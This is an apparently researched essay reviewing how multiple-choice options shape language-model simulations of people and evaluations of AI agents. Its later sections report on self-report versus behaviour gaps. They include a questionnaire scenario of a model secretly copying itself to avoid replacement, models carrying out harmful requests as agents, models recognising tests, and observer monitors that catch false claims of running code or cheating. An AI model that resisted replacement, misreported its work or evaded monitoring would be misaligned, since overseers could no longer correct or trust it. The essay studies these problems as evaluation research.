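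Each combination of model and prompt made 10,000 choices. To compare the resulting mix of actions with the program's, Buitrago López and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If action i has share pᵢ in one mix and qᵢ in the other, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common. If the program reads 80% of the time and a model reads 50% of the time, with one other action making up the rest, it is about 0.07.

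| Model | Base prompt | Guided prompt | Probabilistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.359 | 0.223 | 0.278 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.113 | 0.672 | 0.035 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.132 |

Each model did best with a different prompt. GPT-OSS had both the best and the worst result. The guided prompt described following and unfollowing as ordinary actions and warned against ignoring them, which led GPT-OSS to follow people most of the time. With the base prompt, Llama posted and replied far too much. The guided prompt partly corrected this, but with it Llama liked too many posts.

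The best result, an overall divergence of 0.035 for GPT-OSS with the probabilistic prompt, is less good than it looks. The divergence was 0.027 for passive users but between 0.166 and 0.180 for the other three types. The overall figure is low because passive users are the majority and because one type's excess of an action can offset another's shortage.

The comparison also includes no real users. A large divergence means that the model departed from the researchers' table, which could happen because the model's behavior is closer to that of real people than the table is. The test is still right for a researcher who has good reasons for the table and wants the simulation to follow it.

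The program chose 10,000 actions in 7 seconds, while the language models took between 16 minutes and 2.6 hours, or 135 to 1,337 times as long. A researcher who already knows the probabilities can save time by letting a program choose the actions and using a language model only to write the posts.

Giving a model the exact probabilities didn't reliably work, likely because a model can describe a distribution much more accurately than it can sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this in five tasks with known probabilities. When a model had to describe the distribution, its answer was on average 0.03 from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had to give one random answer per call, the distance was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt. Reminders, examples and step-by-step reasoning helped little. *The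 Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model can identify the right policy and still fail to sample actions from it. A simulation can avoid the problem by asking the model for probabilities and having a program draw the action.

### When the list leaves something out

A list of actions can look sensible but omit an important one. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, simulated more than 12,000 people leaving a football stadium after a graduation ceremony and compared the simulated crowd with video of the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies.

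The first version of the simulation had no language model. Everyone waited for a while and then walked to the nearest exit. The part of the stadium used for the comparison emptied too quickly. The number of people there fell to half its peak after 7.8 minutes, compared with 11.3 and 11.8 minutes in the videos. In the second version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose each person's action from a list that included walking to an exit, going to a family member and waiting. People walked in more realistic directions, but the area emptied even faster.

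The videos showed families meeting on the track and taking photographs near the stage. The list of actions included waiting, but not going somewhere as a family and staying there. Zhao and colleagues added that action and kept the same language model. The error in the number of people present fell in all 16 settings they compared, by a median of 276 people.

Without the videos, the second version could have been mistaken for evidence that GPT-6 Luna plays people who are in a hurry to leave, when the hurry came at least partly from the list of actions. The improvement isn't entirely due to the model either, because Zhao and colleagues chose the possible gathering places partly from what they had seen in the videos.

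### Six models in four crises

No list could include everything a government might do in an international crisis, but training exercises use lists so that an instructor can run them in an afternoon or two. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and options that graduate students in the United States had received in four such exercises. The exercises concerned the Middle East, the Arctic, US-China-Taiwan tensions, and a wildfire in the US.

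Each group of students played one country or organisation. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.0% | 33.3% |
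| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 3 | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25.4% | 22.5% |

With three to six options, random picks would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly exceeded that range in the first round, but none exceeded it in the second. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models approximate human decisions at first, then update their strategies differently as the situation becomes more complex.

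A simpler explanation is that the model had no results to respond to. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before playing the second. Under the published prompt, a model makes the decisions for both rounds in a single reply. It also had to decide for all the countries at once, whereas each group of students played only one. A fair test of how models update their strategies would give them the same information between rounds as the students had.

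Part of the decline also comes from averaging different exercises. Agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise, which counts only towards the first round. Gemini matched the students on 34 of the 63 first-round decisions, or 54%. If 14 of those matches came from the 18 wildfire decisions, its score on the other three exercises would be 20 out of 45, or 44%.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Nothing had happened between the rounds, so the models can't have been reacting to events. They may predict that crises get worse, or the second round may have offered harsher options. Yet stability and de-escalation were the main theme in about a third of their written explanations.

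Solopova and colleagues don't report how often two groups of students in the same role would agree with each other. If they agreed only 55% of the time, Gemini's first-round score would be about as high as a model could get. The students also had to choose from the same list as the models, so agreement between them doesn't show what either would have proposed without it.

### Recommendations without a list

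An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), did not give models a list of actions. It described a crisis between the US and China in the Taiwan Strait and had five models write a recommendation to the US president. The aim was to measure how much a model's advice changes when it receives the same prompt again.

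For this they needed to measure how different two pieces of text are. They used BERTScore, which turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and combines the similarities into a score that is about 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. Shrivastava and colleagues had each model write 20 recommendations, which makes 190 pairs. The inconsistency score is the average over all pairs of

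1 − BERTScore

They checked the score by having GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter its own answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging the sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore treated scores of 0.25 or more as evidence of at least some difference in meaning.

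All five models were more inconsistent than rewording alone would explain, and GPT-4 was the most inconsistent. One pair of its recommendations scored 0.73. The first advised holding talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised holding a closed session of the UN Security Council, setting up a hotline, spending $200 million on automated defence systems and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons against the other side's militia boats.

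Now suppose that GPT-4 had chosen from a list with these options:

- Seek talks while strengthening defences.
- Impose sanctions.
- Blockade the other side's ports.
- Strike first.

Withdrawing a ship and letting crews fire flares at boats carry very different risks, but both recommendations fit the first option. GPT-4 could have picked that option 20 times out of 20 and looked consistent, even if it had switched between the two recommendations.

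The inconsistency score can also overstate how much two answers differ. Both of GPT-4's recommendations combine diplomacy at the UN with stronger defences, and a president might see them as much the same advice. The threshold of 0.25 also comes from altered copies of a single text. Two people's independent write-ups of the same plan would probably differ more than a text and a copy with synonyms swapped in. Having a model write up the same plan 20 times would show how much of the score comes from wording.

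The models remained inconsistent when Shrivastava and colleagues made them less random by lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token. The main experiment used a temperature of 1.0. At 0.2, the OpenAI models' inconsistency scores were still higher than the researchers would expect from texts with the same meaning. The same was true at zero, where a model always takes the most likely token, if the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

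The models became more consistent after a misfire from a US ship caused Chinese casualties in the simulation. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this was because fewer responses were reasonable at that point. A list of options narrows the choice much further, so some of the consistency researchers measure with a list may come from the list itself. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the difference between measuring with and without a list doesn't depend on the model.

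### Options that include the outcome

In some simulations, the model writes its own list before choosing from it. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this to simulate the work and private lives of ten people over 60 days. At each step, the model wrote several ways a person's next action could go, from good to bad, and one of them became the attempted action.

Gong and colleagues first had the model playing the person choose the person's actions. It tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when the prompt told it to consider setbacks. They then gave the choice to a separate model, which tended to choose the same kind of actions. As a result, the simulated people finished long projects unrealistically fast.

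The options partly explain this. A person can choose to submit a paper but not how the reviewers respond. If the options are "submits the paper, and the reviewers accept it" and "submits the paper, and the reviewers want more experiments", picking the first is hardly a mistake. A next-action question has the same fault if an option reads "Leo tells Dana about the milk, and she thanks him". Concordia avoids this by having the game master decide the outcome after the agent says what it is trying to do.

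Gong and colleagues instead had a program pick one of the candidates at random, with equal probability. A judge model then determined whether the action could happen fully, partly or not at all. To test the effect of the random pick, they continued the simulation for 14 days with and without it. Without it, the share of actions that didn't happen as stated fell from 49% to 19%, and exact repetitions of earlier actions rose from 2% to 8%.

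That shows a real effect on the simulation, though each version ran only once, but it doesn't show that 49% is realistic. When every candidate has the same chance, the rate of setbacks depends on how many bad outcomes the model writes. If it writes two good outcomes and two bad ones for making a cup of tea, half of the attempts go wrong. Gong and colleagues judged whether events were coherent within the simulated world and didn't compare them with real lives.

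### Following the number instead of the action

Researchers sometimes want to know what an agent would have done in different circumstances, given what it actually did. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed list of actions can distort the answer. In the paper's example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, and researchers want to know what the same agent would have done if it had met a lion.

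| Option | Bear in the woods | Lion in the jungle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear | A cautious action |
| 2 | Hide | Face the lion |
| 3 | Run away | A cautious action |

Existing methods for predicting what an agent would have done in a different situation work at the level of tokens. When a language model picks a token at random, this is equivalent to adding a random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. A token-level method works out which random numbers could have made "2" win in the woods and reuses them in the jungle. This always makes "2" more likely than it would be with fresh random numbers. If "2" meant hiding from a bear in the woods but means confronting a lion in the jungle, the method therefore predicts that an agent that hid from the bear is especially likely to confront the lion.

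Pona and colleagues replace the number with a description of what the action means, here whether it is cautious or courageous. If the agent was cautious with the bear, they raise the probability of whichever options are cautious with the lion:

P(option | cautious) = P(option) × P(cautious | option) / P(cautious)

Suppose the model would normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Options 1 and 3 are cautious, so P(cautious) is 50%. If the agent is certain to be cautious again, the probabilities become 40%, 0% and 60%. The full method also allows for the chance that the agent's caution doesn't carry over.

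The researchers found the same fault in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for harmful or dishonest actions. In one scene, a small model chose option 0, which caused physical harm. In a second scene, the token-level method made option 0 more likely, while the new method favoured the options that also caused harm. The second scene had one more option, so the token-level method had no random number for the extra option, and the researchers had to fill in a zero. These are individual examples and not a measured error rate.

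A researcher may rerun a simulation with the same random seed, the starting value for the software's random numbers, so that the one fact they changed is the only difference between the runs. But if the options are in a different order in the second run, the repeated random numbers may make the agent more likely to choose the same letter, which now stands for a different action.

Someone who compares actions by meaning has to decide which aspects of meaning matter. For example, hiding and running away are both cautious, but they are opposites if the question is whether the agent stays where it is.

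### Scoring the whole spread of answers

All of this assumes that there is one right action, but people in the same position often do different things. A single answer key then has the same fault as exact match with the simulated shoppers, because it gives a higher score to a model that always takes the most common action than to one that varies as people do. Suppose 60% of people in Leo's place would warn Dana about the milk, 30% would hand it over anyway, 10% would pour her some water and nobody would lock a bicycle.

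*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) has a model predict what share of a group chose each option in a multiple-choice question, then compares all the predicted shares with the real ones. It combines 20 existing datasets of people's answers, which cover opinions, moral dilemmas and risky choices, among other topics, and include participants from over 130 countries.

The score starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

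TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here P is the human distribution and Q the model's. Hu and colleagues compare this distance with that of U, a uniform guess that gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0. In the kitchen example, the uniform guess gives each option 25%, and its distance from the human shares is ½ (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25) = 0.40.

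| Prediction | Warns | Hands over | Water | Bicycle | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as people | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Close to people | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 75 |
| Always warns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.40 | 0 |

A model that always warns Dana would score 100% if the warning were the answer key, but by this formula it does no better than a uniform guess. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero on a question where people's answers are evenly spread.

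Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Models predicted opinions better than they predicted choices between actions, such as whether to take a gamble. Extra reasoning made no meaningful difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

The most useful result for simulations comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and on the most divided questions tuning made the predictions worse. Tuning teaches a model to give one good answer, which makes it less suited to reproducing the range of answers a group would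 give.

A high score here wouldn't guarantee a good simulation. Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state percentages, because that gave better predictions than the models' token probabilities. But an agent in a simulation has to make one choice at a time, and a model that states the right percentages may still not choose in those proportions. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also finds significant differences between ways of getting closed answers from the same models in simulated surveys. A researcher would therefore need to test the method the simulation will use.

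SimBench also uses a fixed list of options. Its human data show what share of people chose each option they were offered, and Hu and colleagues themselves call for tests of interactive and open-ended behaviour.

### The case for open-ended simulation

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue that simulated people should usually answer in their own words. They looked at 53 studies that simulate people with language models. Only 11 included any free text, and only four relied mainly on it.

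Their arguments come from long experience with surveys. Respondents to open questions raise topics that the researcher never thought of, while a list of options steers them towards the researcher's categories. Free answers also show how a respondent understood the question. A simulated voter who is sceptical about climate policy might mention the cost of heating or distrust of scientists, but the option "disagree" would not distinguish between these reasons. Similarly, an agent that can act freely might take an action that the researcher would not have listed.

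Ma and colleagues offer no experiments. Free text doesn't by itself make a simulation more realistic, and the prompt can steer a free answer too. They acknowledge that most findings about bias in simulated answers come from closed questions, so nobody knows yet whether open questions reduce the bias or increase it.

Researchers also have to turn free answers into data. Social scientists do this by coding, which means sorting answers into categories according to written rules. Two people usually code the same answers independently and then settle their disagreements. In the kitchen example, they would have to decide whether pouring the milk away belongs with warning Dana, since both keep the milk out of the batter, or needs its own category because Leo never tells her why.

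Coding recommendations by hand takes time. For their first experiment alone, Shrivastava and colleagues collected 2,000 recommendations (20 in each of 20 simulations for each of five models). At two minutes per recommendation, two people each coding every recommendation would need about 133 hours in total. A language model can do this much faster, and Ma and colleagues report promising results, but people still have to check a sample of its coding.

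Grading free answers is even harder, partly because few datasets contain such answers from real people along with enough information about them to build matching agents. Ma and colleagues consider BERTScore and similar measures inadequate for judging realism, since a realistic answer needn't resemble any particular reference text. They want researchers to check whether answers fit the simulated person, vary as much as people's answers do and match real data. They also warn that the choice of prompts and categories can shape the findings, which gives researchers many ways to get the result they hoped for.

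A closed list has that last problem too, and there it is harder to detect. Someone can reread badly sorted free answers and sort them again, but if the list lacked an option, there is no record of which agents would have chosen it. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing options by first letting a small number of agents act freely, coding what they do, and using the resulting categories as the list for the full simulation. In the stadium simulation, a few hundred free answers might have included "find Mum and Dad by the stage for a photo" before anyone simulated 12,000 people heading for the exits.

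## What models choose on paper and what they do in tasks

When an agent in a simulated stadium picks "walk to the exit", it leaves, because in the simulation the choice is the action. Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to judge AI systems that act in people's email, files and web browsers. For these systems, they have to infer what a model does in a situation from what it picks when it reads about one.

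Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that nobody has justified the inference behind tests that briefly describe a situation and treat the model's answer as a sign of how safe or ethical it is. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. A model can pick the second option just by knowing what a babysitter's job is.

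### From a description to an agent at work

The argument has five steps:

1. Safety depends on a model's tendencies, meaning what it usually does, and not only on what it is able to do.
2. The riskiest systems are agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold (the software around the model).
3. A questionnaire tests the model without the scaffold, in a few described situations. The result applies to agents only if the answers carry over to the model inside a scaffold (scaffold-generalization) and to the many other situations an agent will meet (situation-generalization).
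4. An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its possible outputs, its interaction with its surroundings and its internal processing. Each difference can change what it does.
5. The answers are therefore poor evidence about agents until someone shows that they carry over.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the fourth step with a model that works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. The differences look roughly like this:

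| | Questionnaire | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A paragraph stating that the model will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself | Chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email that mentions a new model version |
| Outputs | "Copy" or "don't copy" | Any command the software can carry out |
| Interaction | One answer | Many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones |
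| Internal processing | Usually no plan or memory | Plans, notes and retrieved information |

The questionnaire highlights the fact that matters and suggests what to do about it, whereas the agent in the task would have to work out from the email that it is being replaced and then think of copying itself. The kitchen question gives similar help.

For the fourth step, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They also cite an experiment in which a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This is weaker evidence because it shows a difference in ability, and a model can become more able without changing its tendencies.

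They consider two reasons why questionnaire answers might still match what a model does in tasks. First, a model might process a description just as it would process the real situation. This is doubtful, because models can often tell a test from real use and may change their answers when the wording changes slightly. Second, a model might correctly predict its own behaviour, which would require it to know what it would do and report it honestly. But pretraining text contains no record of the model's behaviour, since the model doesn't exist yet, and later training does little to reward accurate self-prediction. Training on people's approval can also teach a model to give the answer people like.

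Answers might also correlate with behaviour for reasons that nobody understands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young set this possibility aside because it doesn't explain why the inference would work. A reliable correlation would still be enough for a practical test. APTBench's questions helped predict how well finished agents would repair software, although this is an ability rather than a tendency.

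Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and accept that a well-designed questionnaire could be valid for models that only chat. To validate a questionnaire for agents, they propose training some models to have a known bad tendency and checking whether it identifies them across different scaffolds and situations. Nobody has done anything comparable for the models in the crisis exercises, which only had to name their actions.

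### Reported habits and observed habits

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide data on whether models can report their own tendencies. They had 18 models carry out 86 open-ended everyday tasks, three times each. The models could search the web, run code and ask questions to a user played by another language model. A model judge labelled each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as whether the model asked questions before answering.

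Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each aspect. The instructions asked what the model usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in varying orders. These were some of the most common answers:

| Behaviour | Chosen in self-reports | Observed in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when revising its work | 96.4% | 22.9% |
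| Explains that requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Asks questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Uses the user's circumstances to shape the answer | 100% | 95.9% |
| Gives its first result without a visible check | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 67.9% | 27.4% |

The question about mistakes covers how the assistant presents a revision after the user points out a problem. Three of the options are to explain the change without accepting fault, mention the change without giving a reason, or revise without saying what was wrong.

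The gap between 96.4% and 22.9% doesn't by itself show that the models were wrong about their own behaviour. Suppose a model admits its mistake in 40% of revisions and takes each of the other three options in 20%. Admission is then its typical behaviour, so it should choose that answer every time. Its self-reported rate would be 100% and its observed rate 40%, even though it answered correctly.

It is fairer to compare each model's most common answer with its most common behaviour. All 14 models chose admission most often, although one chose another option equally often. Admission was the most common observed behaviour for only one model. So on this question, most models' usual answer did not match their usual behaviour.

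Over all 23 questions, the most common answer matched the most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Some of the mismatches could be due to the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 83.5% of the labels checked.

The models often gave flattering answers, but they also reported applying requirements inconsistently far more often than they did so in the tasks. Song and colleagues warn that they thought of desirability as an explanation only after seeing the results, and that the comparison doesn't establish a general bias towards desirable answers.

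The repeated answers are also a poor estimate of how often a model does something. Song and colleagues compared the full spread of answers with that of behaviours, using a score of 1 for identical spreads and 0 for no overlap. The models' answers averaged 0.479, less than the 0.581 expected from random answers. The score is low mostly because the question asks for typical behaviour, so a model should give the same answer all ten times even if its behaviour varies from task to task. A simulation that drew an agent's actions from such answers would make the agent far too predictable.

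The answers were hardly specific to the model that gave them. A model's most common answers matched the most common behaviours of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, almost as often as they matched its own. Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the questions and other models' behaviour on 31.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched other models' behaviour better than its own.

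These questions are about habits, whereas a next-action question describes one particular scene. A model could misjudge how often it admits mistakes and still correctly predict what it would say to a user who has just found a mistake. A better test of self-knowledge would give the model the same information it has when it acts.

### Knowing AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, gave models much more of this information. They tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy.

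In one of the evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, with a separate rate for each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and scored its predictions by their correlation with the measured ones. A model therefore did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave way more often, even if all its estimates were too low. If it predicted the same rate for every subject, it scored zero.

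They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlations over all the evaluations.

| Information given to the model | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. This comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging removes some of the individual errors. When Blandfort and Pawar instead compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

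On the tests of whether agents follow company policy, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so the models could have known a great deal about themselves. Their failure to describe themselves could be due to similar behavior on the evaluation that measures how many questions a model gets right in each subject. The models behaved nearly alike on that one, with only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation specific to the model.

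Naming the model did change the rates it predicted. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Someone who wants to know whether a model will misbehave may therefore get a less biased answer by asking about AI agents in general.

When models had only descriptions, forced choices did better than direct questions about rates. Asking which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. On some evaluations, models had denied almost everything when asked for a rate, which they couldn't do when choosing between two situations. But forced choice had no advantage once models saw the exact test questions, scoring 0.22 against 0.24 for direct prediction.

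These results are clearest for tests with a single response. On longer tasks, the model saw only the opening state, so a poor prediction could also mean that it couldn't foresee how the task would develop. Self-reports from three of the underlying models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than those of smaller models, though stronger models have appeared since.

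Models' self-reports also correlate weakly with human ratings of their behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), models rated statements about themselves, such as how readily they refuse ambiguous requests. People then rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that figure is very uncertain.

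Contreras also wrote four-option questions about described situations to measure the same tendencies as the statements. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so they can't both be a good guide to how the models behave. But there were only five four-option questions for each tendency, which makes their rankings less reliable. The comparison with human ratings used the statements, so it doesn't show whether the four-option questions would have predicted behaviour better.

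### When the choice is the behaviour

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a much closer match between what models reported and what they chose. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, they told the models to choose one task from each pair and do it.

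The larger the difference between a model's ratings of two tasks, the more likely it was to choose the one with the higher rating. Each model chose from every pair of tasks twice. When it chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks didn't differ significantly.

In this experiment, Nahum and colleagues stopped each response after the choice and a short justification, so the models never carried out the tasks they chose. The models believed, so to speak, that the choice would have consequences, but the recorded behaviour was still a pick from two options. The rating and the choice were both short replies to a description of a task, so comparing them involved none of the differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent.

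In a separate experiment, the models did carry out tasks. Their advance ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of their work, as scored by a model judge, so the ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in quality. Even this correlation need not reflect motivation. The tasks included counting from one to a billion, which a model may rate low because it is tedious and will also fail to complete. A model that could tell which tasks were feasible would produce a positive correlation without having any preferences.

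The study also tests whether a model can distinguish between tasks, whereas Song and colleagues' questionnaire tests whether it can distinguish itself from other models. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, and people's guesses about what would motivate a typical human correlated with the ratings at 0.47. Much of the match between ratings and choices could therefore come from shared ideas about which tasks are dull. Comparing each model's ratings with the other four models' choices would show how much of the match was specific to the model.

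Nahum and colleagues also found that promising $1,000 for one of the tasks or threatening punishment made models choose it more often, while calling it futile made them avoid it. This is good evidence about how models choose between described tasks, and it applies directly to simulations in which agents choose from a list, because there the pick becomes the action. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent would keep working on the task after choosing it.

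### Distractors from other models

If models mostly know how AI assistants behave in general, a test of self-knowledge needs wrong answers that other AI assistants would give. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B on questions of this kind about its own behaviour. The researchers added a role called the observer, which uses the same model as the assistant but is rewarded only for describing the assistant accurately.

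In these training questions, the observer is given a user's prompt and has to identify a property of the assistant's response. The distractors come from four other models' responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a joke. One model opens with a greeting, another says "Sure, here's one", a third asks what kind of joke the user wants, and Qwen starts with the joke. All four openings are plausible for an AI assistant, so the observer has to predict which one Qwen would use.

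These distractors resemble the carton of sour milk, because each would be right in an alternative scenario, here one where a different model is answering. The answer key is what Qwen does, so no author has to decide what a sensible assistant should do. The design also avoids distractors that no model would produce.

General knowledge can still help if Qwen is often the most typical of the five models. An observer that always picks the most typical response would then score above chance without knowing anything specific to Qwen. The researchers could prevent this by asking the same question about each of the five models, with one response from each as the options. Every response would then be right once and wrong four times, as in the balanced lists from Visual Commonsense Reasoning. They would also have to remove questions on which two models respond the same way, because a distractor would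 also be correct.

### Keys that hold over repeated runs

An answer key based on a single run may not match the model's usual behaviour. If Qwen starts with the joke in 60% of runs, a key from one run will not match 40% of the time.

The clearest safeguard in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is in its test of whether Qwen changes its moral judgement to please the user. To establish Qwen's neutral judgement, the researchers asked each question in three wordings, five times each, and kept it only if Qwen gave the same answer in at least four of the five runs for every wording. A model that answered yes or no at random, with equal probability, would pass on about 1.3% of questions, while one that gave the same answer 95% of the time would pass on about 93%. They then added an opinion opposed to Qwen's judgement and again required four of five runs to agree.

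This makes the keys much more reliable, but it removes the questions on which Qwen's behaviour varies. A high score on the rest doesn't show that an observer can predict less settled behaviour. To test that, the researchers could ask the observer for probabilities and compare them with how often Qwen gives each response. They did this in another part of the training, where the observer had to estimate how likely a behaviour was after a change to the prompt.

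A separate test used 489 multiple-choice questions about Qwen's response before Qwen had written it. The questions covered the response's topic, opening words, degree of commitment, format, and the specific example or value it would include. The answer keys again came from several sampled responses.

| Predictor | All questions | Specific example or value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, trained to interpret Qwen's internal activity | 71% | 71% |
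| Trained observer | 63% | 60% |
| Original Qwen, asked about itself | 58% | 62% |
| Original Qwen, asked about a transcript in the third person | 50% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model | 48% | 35% |
| Larger model trained on the observer's data | 43% | 31% |

Even without training, Qwen predicted its own responses 10 points better than GLM-5.3 predicted them. The advantage was largest, at 27 points, for the specific example or value. Qwen also did better when asked about itself than when asked about a transcript. This seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have almost no special knowledge of themselves.

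Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that could reconcile the results. When a model processes a prompt, its internal activity may already contain information about its response. But how often it gives in to users across many subjects isn't contained in the processing of any single prompt. A model could therefore be able to predict which joke it is about to tell but not how often it admits mistakes. By this reasoning, a question about the model's next step in one fully described situation is more likely to be informative than a question about its habits.

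The trained observer was also good at detecting misbehaviour in finished responses, such as false claims to have run code. The researchers measured how often each method rated a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907 over five evaluations, and asking the assistant directly averaged 0.776.

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's internal activity helps the observer. It probably does, but the comparison may exaggerate how much. Another outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts without this training, so the two trained models may have been poor monitors.

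The study tested only Qwen and didn't evaluate the observer's free responses. Most of its questions concern a single reply. Its closest test of an agent at work is a set of 40 proposed actions from software repairs. The observer has to decide whether an action is an attempt to cheat, but doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next.

Repeated runs are harder to use as an answer key for longer tasks. If an agent takes its usual action 90% of the time at each step, it will do so at all ten steps of a task in only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). That sequence would meet a rule requiring the same ten actions in four of five runs only about 5% of the time. Restarting every run from the same recorded point would give a stable key for each step, but then, as in BehaviorChain's main test, the agent would never face the results of its own earlier choices.
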